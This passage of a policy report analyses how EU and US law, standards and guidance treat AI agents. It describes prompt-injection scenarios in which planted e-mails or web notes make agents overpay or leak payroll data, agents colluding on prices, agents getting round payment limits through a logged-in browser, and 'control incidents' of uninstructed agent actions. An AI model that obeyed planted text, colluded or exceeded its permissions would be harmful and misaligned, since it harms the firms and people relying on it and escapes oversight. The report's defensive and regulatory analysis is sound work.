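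So the Act's security rule will protect the recruiter whose agent reads a hidden instruction in a CV, but not the manager whose agent pays a thief. This is because the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, which is hard to define for an agent that can do almost anything. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that markets a system for general use without consistently excluding high-risk uses will be treated as intending them. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent doing it, for example screening CVs. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that, under the draft, linked agents serving one high-risk purpose count as a single system, and that human review of the output doesn't change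 the classification. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A firm can also become a provider without developing a model. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. The organisation would take on the provider's duties to manage risks, document the system and assess its conformity. If it had bought a finished recruitment agent, it would normally be a deployer, with lighter duties such as assigning competent people to oversee the agent.

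Under a grace period for older systems, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model until it makes a significant change to the design. The Omnibus's explanatory text doesn't settle whether giving an agent a new tool or replacing its model counts as such a change.

### Duties on the makers of powerful models

Article 55 applies to the provider of the model underneath an agent if that model is a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". This category includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and others that the European Commission designates. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that designation. Giving a model more tools can therefore change its legal status as well as its threat model.

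These providers must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep their models secure and evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The security duty mainly protects the model itself, for example from theft. The Dublin firm can't rely on it to ensure that an agent built on the model will resist a planted e-mail.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers if those are not enough. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

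A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet the duties. Its safety chapter treats access to tools and the level of human oversight as possible sources of systemic risk. Under the chapter, evaluators should test a model with tools and supporting software like those it will have in use, and red-teaming is one of the listed test methods. Possible safeguards include ways to identify models, specialised protocols for agents to communicate, and tools for monitoring incidents. The Code sets no limit on how often an injection may succeed. Providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply.

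The main gap is that a single stolen payment is not a systemic risk, although a weakness that lets someone rob thousands of firms might be. Supervision is also divided between the AI Office, which generally supervises both the model and the agent when one company makes both, and national authorities, which supervise most other agents.

### Leaks and security flaws

If a planted e-mail makes the firm's agent send payroll records to a stranger, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not the agent is high-risk. The firm is the controller because it decides why and how to use its employees' data. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that an agent's autonomy doesn't shift this responsibility. The authority also warned about agents' memories, which should keep different users' data apart and let the firm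 erase that data.

The firm must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the employees if the risk is high. A covert attack may delay the start of that period by months. The firm also had a duty to secure the data, and employees can claim compensation for harm caused by a violation of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate. This could be difficult for a firm that gave an agent access to the payroll and the open internet and relied on a warning in the prompt.

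The Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. It would cover a coding agent that programmers install, but may not cover a purely web-based agent. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first report due within 24 hours. The full security requirements take effect on 11 December 2027.

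A flaw such as Claude Code's overly broad list of safe commands is clearly a vulnerability. The Act's definition also includes a "susceptibility" that someone can exploit, which may cover a model's general tendency to obey planted text. A literal reading could require manufacturers to report every successful injection they learn of, including those they have no fix for. It is unclear whether regulators want that.

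For a high-risk agent, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity rules in Article 15 of the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues describe this as a substitute for meeting those rules directly. The Omnibus clarifies that this applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 rules, so a declaration that omits prompt injection should do little to show compliance.

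### An inventory of actions

Because so many laws may apply, Nannini and colleagues argue that compliance should start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. To determine which laws apply, the provider asks whether each tool processes personal data, interacts with a connected product, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. Searching a mailbox, for example, falls under the GDPR and the confidentiality rules for electronic communications, while connecting to a bank may fall under financial rules.

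This is good advice, partly because the same list helps with security. A firm that had listed everything the manager's browser could reach would have noticed the bank login. But the list can't always show whether a use is high-risk. An agent that reads and ranks documents may make the same tool calls for job applications as for suppliers' brochures, and only the first use is high-risk. No one can write a complete list for an agent that runs any command or finds new tools as it works, either. The provider would first have to restrict the agent and then list what it can still do.

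Their bolder claim is that high-risk agents with untraceable drift in their behaviour cannot currently comply with the Act. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess whether it meets the requirements. A later change that the provider didn't foresee, and that affects compliance or the system's purpose, may require a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues separate three ways in which an agent may change:

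- **Planned adaptation**, such as choosing from a documented set of tools, needs no new assessment if the provider tested it beforehand.
- **Further training on users' data** may need one if the original assessment didn't cover it.
- **Emergent drift**, such as memories that gradually change what the agent does, is the hardest case, because the provider may not notice it.

According to this argument, a provider that can't tell whether the agent still behaves as it did when assessed can't show that human oversight, accuracy and security remain adequate. Nannini and colleagues recommend regularly saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies, and comparing its behaviour with the original test results.

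The paper calls its claim "the current legal position", but the high-risk requirements did not apply when it was published in April 2026, and the Omnibus has since postponed them. The claim is more convincing as a prediction for December 2027, since Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. But it relies heavily on the word "untraceable", because a provider that can't detect changes in an agent will obviously struggle to prove that nothing important has changed. The number of agents this describes matters more, and the paper doesn't measure it.

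A payment cap enforced outside the model would still work after such drift. But an agent that ranks job applicants could become unfair without using any new tool or permission, so its provider would need to keep testing its rankings.

### High prices without an agreement

The two printers whose agents both learned to quote €1,900 instead of €1,500 may not have broken any law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from restricting competition through agreements, decisions of their associations or "concerted practices". Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade.

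A concerted practice can be looser than an agreement, but the companies must still knowingly cooperate instead of competing. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court of Justice held that similar prices prove such cooperation only if nothing else plausibly explains them. In *Brooke Group*, decided the same year, the US Supreme Court said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful.

| How the sellers' prices came about | Likely legal position |
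|---|---|
| The owners agree on a price and their agents apply it | Illegal |
| Both owners knowingly let one supplier's software coordinate their prices | Illegal |
| The agents agree on prices by message, without their owners' knowledge | Probably illegal, but largely untested |
| Each agent only watches the other's public prices | Generally legal |

When agents message each other, it may be unclear what their owners know. In *Eturas* (2016), travel agencies used a booking system whose operator sent them a message about limiting discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they distanced themselves from it, but that sending the message didn't alone prove they knew of it. If only a firm's agent has read such a message, a court would have to decide whether the firm knew of it. If the court decided that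 it didn't, a firm could protect itself by never looking at what its agent reads.

Agents that only watch prices are harder for the law to handle. In 1962 the American lawyer Donald Turner argued against treating this kind of behaviour as an agreement, because a court couldn't sensibly order a company to ignore its rivals' likely reactions. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers choose to keep prices high and can choose to stop. AI agents weaken Turner's objection because a court could order a company to change its agent's instructions, and Fish and colleagues found that a few lines of a prompt can substantially change prices. But the court would still have to distinguish collusion from ordinary responses to costs, and a broad rule could punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

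California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, restricts the use of a "common pricing algorithm", which it defines as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using one as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another person into adopting the price it recommends. Two printing companies whose agents run on the same model might be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would not break this rule without a conspiracy or coercion.

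The law may matter more at the start of a case. A plaintiff under California's antitrust statute now only has to plead facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action. More plaintiffs may therefore get far enough to demand evidence, such as the agents' prompts and notes. They must still prove a conspiracy at trial.

New York has a narrower law, in force since December 2025, on software that sets residential rents. It treats landlords as having agreed not to compete if they knowingly or recklessly follow recommendations from software that pools data from several landlords. The law comes closer to removing the need for a traditional agreement, but it wouldn't apply to printers, or to landlords' AI agents that each work alone using public advertisements.

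### Who pays when an injected agent overpays?

Suppose the Dublin firm tells its agent to order paper listed at €1,400 on an online marketplace. A planted note on the page says the manager has accepted a new price, and the agent pays €1,900. The agent can't owe anyone the extra €500, because software is not a legal person. The table shows who might owe it.

| Party | Probable position | What is unsettled |
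|---|---|---|
| Whoever planted the note | Owes the full loss, if the firm can find them | Little |
| Model provider | Owes what its contract promises; Article 55 gives the firm no refund | Whether ignoring a known weakness is negligent |
| Agent's developer, if separate | Owes what its contract promises | Which safeguards a buyer can expect |
| Tool operator, here the marketplace or bank | The marketplace is usually not liable for a note it didn't know about; the bank must refund unauthorised payments | Whether a hijacked agent's payment was authorised |
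| Deployer, here the firm | Bears the loss unless it can recover it from someone else | Whether the purchase binds it |
| User, here the manager | Usually owes nothing for an honest mistake | How careless an approval must be |

If the seller wrote the note, the firm can probably cancel the purchase for fraud. If a stranger wrote it and the seller knew nothing, the seller will argue that it received a normal order and may keep the money.

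Courts have little experience with such orders. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld automated currency trades at about 250 times the market rate. The court asked what the programmer had known, because the trading program followed fixed rules. That approach is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer can't predict each purchase. A Dublin court wouldn't have to follow the decision.

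The bank's liability depends on whether the payment was authorised. The bank will probably argue that it was, because the firm connected the agent to its account and accepted the agent's orders as its own. The firm could reply that it had consented only to a payment of €1,400. That argument would be stronger if the bank had received this limit than if the limit appeared only in the agent's prompt. Firms can also agree to weaker protection than consumers get.

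Product liability law is unlikely to help. A new EU directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Nannini and colleagues apply it to a client who loses money because a financial agent used old data. This seems to be a mistake, since the directive compensates individuals for injury and for certain damage to property and data, but not for purely financial loss. It wouldn't cover the Dublin firm's €500 either. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove.

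The firm would therefore have to rely on its contracts and on national negligence law, which often restricts claims for purely financial loss. It would also need evidence of what the manager authorised, what the agent read and who wrote it. If the agent kept no record of where the €1,900 figure came from, the firm might be unable to prove that an injection had occurred.

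## What do standards and official guidance say?

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires "appropriate" security measures but leaves providers to work out which ones. Standards bodies and government agencies are filling in the details, mostly through voluntary documents. Nearly all of these cover prompt injection, but few cover collusion. Most recommend least privilege as the response to an agent's growing action space.

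### The draft standard behind Article 15(5)

The most important standard for Article 15(5) is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), usually called prEN 18282, covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing it at the European Commission's request and opened it to public comment in May 2026.

If they adopt a final version and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, following the standard will create a presumption of conformity. Regulators would presume that a CV-screening agent that met the standard also met the parts of Article 15(5) that the standard covers, unless they had evidence to the contrary. The standard would remain voluntary, but a provider that did not follow it would have to justify its own methods.

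The draft would help resolve whether a planted e-mail is an input designed to make a model "make a mistake", because it defines direct and indirect prompt injection, in much the usual way. It also defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which hardly describes a planted e-mail.

Both definitions require instructions, but some of the refund attacks described earlier contained only a false claim. Under the draft, these attacks might count as model evasion, which it defines broadly as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. They might also count as data poisoning, which includes poisoning the data a system retrieves while in use. A provider that tested only for planted instructions could miss these attacks.

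CEN-CENELEC divides measures against each of five threats, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks, into prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Threats to generative AI get one clause without these divisions. That clause takes up less than a page in the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Agents, permissions and collusion do not appear in any heading in the contents list.

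The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. This may exclude some of the protections that work best against injection, such as narrow credentials and a payment cap in the bank's software. But the draft defines "control" broadly enough to include limits on the damage an attack can do, so an assessor could still ask about those limits.

A tester should be able to check compliance with much of prEN 18282. The standard is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. Its testing chapter covers red-teaming, acceptance criteria, when to repeat tests, and how much the attacker knows, which leaves room for adaptive attacks. However, where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider may use another and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible when no technique stops every injection, but two assessors could disagree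 about whether the same justification is good enough.

### ETSI's baseline

ETSI, a third European standards body, has already published its standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for all kinds of AI systems, from design to retirement. It lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software. Following it won't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission assigned the standards for that purpose to CEN and CENELEC.

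The ETSI standard is based on a code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. Under the code, an AI system should have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and someone should assess the risks of granting them. Developers and operators must also repeat their threat modelling when they add or change a setting.

The second rule comes close to requiring a review whenever an agent's action space grows. An assessor could compare the date of the latest threat model with the date the invoice agent gained its browser. That would show whether the firm did a review, but not whether the reviewers noticed the bank login.

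### NIST's plans for agents

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary for most companies. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, describes direct and indirect prompt injection. It suggests that designers assume injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text, and that they limit the harm, for example by giving different models different permissions. The taxonomy offers a shared vocabulary and advice, but no test that a system can pass or fail.

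In January 2026, NIST asked industry about threats to AI agents, technical controls and ways to assess security. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) lists hijacking, backdoors and data poisoning among the risks NIST identified. On 17 February, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research. The initiative is meant to produce voluntary guidelines, so Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* is wrong, or at least premature, to claim that it made agent risk "a regulatory compliance obligation".

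This work is most developed on identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. NIST asked for comments on controls against prompt injection and on whether permissions should adapt in real time. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project doesn't cover access for external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore help a firm manage its own invoice agent, but not agents from two printing companies that have learned to overcharge it.

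In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that many problems with agents are old. People share their passwords with agents, give them keys that rarely expire and grant them far more access than they need. An ordinary key works for anyone who has it, so its use doesn't show which agent used it or whether it was stolen. NIST recommends narrow, short-lived credentials, which existing standards such as OAuth 2.0 already support. It also warns against asking people for approval too often.

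*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles, which are summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The rules on what it may do should be separate from its decisions, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles list prompt injection as a way to trick an agent into expanding its access.

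A tester could check several of these principles by trying an expired credential or asking the agent to edit its log. NIST has not yet published such tests, and it acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans a practice guide with worked examples. Even a perfect identity system would not stop every injection, because an injected instruction can still make an agent with its own narrow credential pay the wrong amount within its limit.

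NIST's planned overlays could be easier to audit. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies use, to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* includes one overlay for single agents and one for several agents working together. (A September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) On 20 October, 14 months after NIST released the concept paper, both were still proposals. The only draft on the project's page was an outline for predictive AI.

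The overlays are designed to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. That goal works for defending against a worm that spreads from agent to agent, but it is a poor fit for price collusion, because two sellers' agents can overcharge a customer without leaking, corrupting or blocking any information.

### Incident guidance that leaves out injection

On 16 October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards.

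The Hugging Face attack would clearly count as an incident, so this is the American guidance that comes closest to covering collusion. Its recommendations would also have helped there. They include least privilege, single-use infrastructure, and a monitored gateway that lets agents contact only approved addresses. The three agencies tell operators to expect that agents will frequently find misconfigurations, and to practise their response and use independent auditors. Pricing agents that stay within their permissions and never undercut each other would probably not cause an incident under this definition.

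An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed because an adversary directed it, so an injection is not in itself a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot and objects that the monitoring advice omits the credentials agents use to act.

He has a commercial interest in the subject, and ordinary cybersecurity guidance already covers attacks by outsiders. But a firm that sees its agent pay a stranger won't know at first whether the agent was following a planted e-mail, so it should stop the agent, preserve the logs, and decide later what kind of incident it was.

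### Lists and advice for practitioners

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes lists of the most serious risks to software. Its 2025 list for applications that use language models ranks prompt injection first. It also warns of "excessive agency", which it divides into too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. For example, an invoice agent that could add payees, open every account and pay without approval would have all three.

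OWASP's 2026 list for agents also starts with injection, under the heading of goal hijacking. It has separate entries for tool misuse, abuse of privileges, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and failures that spread from one agent to others. Collusion appears as an example under "rogue agents". To contain spreading failures, OWASP recommends limiting in advance how much damage they can do and checking every sensitive tool call against a written policy. A tester can check whether these measures exist, but neither list is a standard with a pass mark.

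In a post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He links his advice to ETSI's work and recommends monitoring failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker refining an attack. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. This advice is useful to a designer, but an auditor would need the firm to say how much risk it can tolerate.

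The 2026 Singapore Consensus has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, with contributions from governments, companies and universities. It sets out ten principles and divides the work for each among the organisations involved. The table shows how the report divides the work for least privilege, with examples for the invoice agent.

| Who | What they should do | For the invoice agent |
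|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Tie permissions to the current task and check tool access before each call | Build the check on payments |
| Deployer | Fit permissions to its own work and set points at which the agent needs new authorisation | Set the payment limit and the supplier list |
| Cloud platform | Provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks | Run the agent away from the manager's browser profile |

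The division is helpful because no single company controls all these protections. It also gives a lot of responsibility to the deployer, which may know the least about security. Under this guidance, it was the firm's job to notice that the agent could use the manager's browser profile to get around the developer's payment check.

The principle for multi-agent systems is mainly about errors that spread and accumulate. The companion report mentions collusion when it cites the classification by Hammond and colleagues, but gives no specific advice on detecting it. It does recommend testing how agents behave together, which might reveal some collusion. The report calls its findings exploratory.

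### How the documents compare

| Document | Injection | Collusion | Changing permissions | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Defines both kinds | No heading on it | No heading on permissions | Required, with acceptance criteria |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Names the indirect kind | Not covered | Only what the system needs; new threat model when settings change | Required before release |
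| NIST AI 100-2 | Describes both kinds | Not covered between agents | Different permissions for different models | None |
| NIST identity principles | Names it as a threat | Not covered | Minimal, temporary and revocable | None yet |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Excluded from "control incidents" | Covers some cases without the name | Least privilege; risk assessment before work starts or resumes | Drills and independent auditors |
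| OWASP list for language models | Ranked first | Not covered | Avoid "excessive agency" | Recommended |
| OWASP list for agents | Ranked first, as goal hijacking | An example of rogue agents | Least privilege | Recommended |
| NCSC post | Main subject | Not covered | Fewer privileges when the model reads untrusted text | Monitoring instead |
| Singapore companion report | Names the indirect kind | Mentioned briefly | Follow the task; increases need authorisation | Continuous red-teaming recommended |

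All nine documents mention injection, though one does so only to exclude it. Only two mention collusion by name, partly because the table compares security documents, which usually assume an outside attacker. For example, prEN 18282 defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", but an agent that colludes with another may be working for the firm it harms. The Australian government's report on multi-agent systems is an exception, since it recommends controls against collusion between organisations' agents. Guidance from competition authorities would probably mention collusion more often than injection.

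Eight of the nine documents include least privilege or something close to it. Most treat it as a property that an agent either has or lacks. The ETSI standard, the October practices and the Singapore companion report also cover what should happen when circumstances change, which better fits the way the invoice agent lost its payment limit.

### Agents whose tools change every week

An audit can go out of date quickly. Suppose an agent gains one tool a week, and each new tool has an independent 1% chance of creating a way around an important limit. The probability that at least one tool does so within a year is about 41%. An auditor who visits once a year would find the gap, on average, six months after it appeared. If the firm reviewed each tool before connecting it and caught four out of five such problems, the probability would fall to about 10%.

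Defenders of standards can reply that a good standard doesn't depend on a particular set of tools. CEN-CENELEC acknowledges in its draft that techniques are still developing, and requires providers to identify the threats relevant to their own system and circumstances. NIST argues that the basic rules of identity and access have been useful for decades and that agents make it more urgent to follow them. The Singapore Consensus adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A stable list of basic controls would therefore do some good even if it missed the newest attacks.

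This defence is convincing for basic failures such as shared passwords and keys that never expire, but weaker for harmful combinations of permitted actions. One reader of the NIST post commented that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Flexible standards also have a drawback, because an assessor can confirm that a firm has a process for reviewing new tools without learning whether the process works.

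A control that describes the result a firm wants also applies to tools that nobody had thought of when the firm wrote it. For example, an agent with a payment tool might gain a browser that is logged in to the bank. "The payment tool has a €2,000 limit" would still be true, but "No payment above €2,000 leaves the account without a person's approval" would become false, because the agent could make larger payments through the bank's website.

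A tester can also check directly how a firm handles change by connecting a harmless new tool to a test account without telling security staff, then seeing whether the agent can use it before anyone has reviewed it. The test takes a few minutes, works for any tool, and could be repeated weekly.
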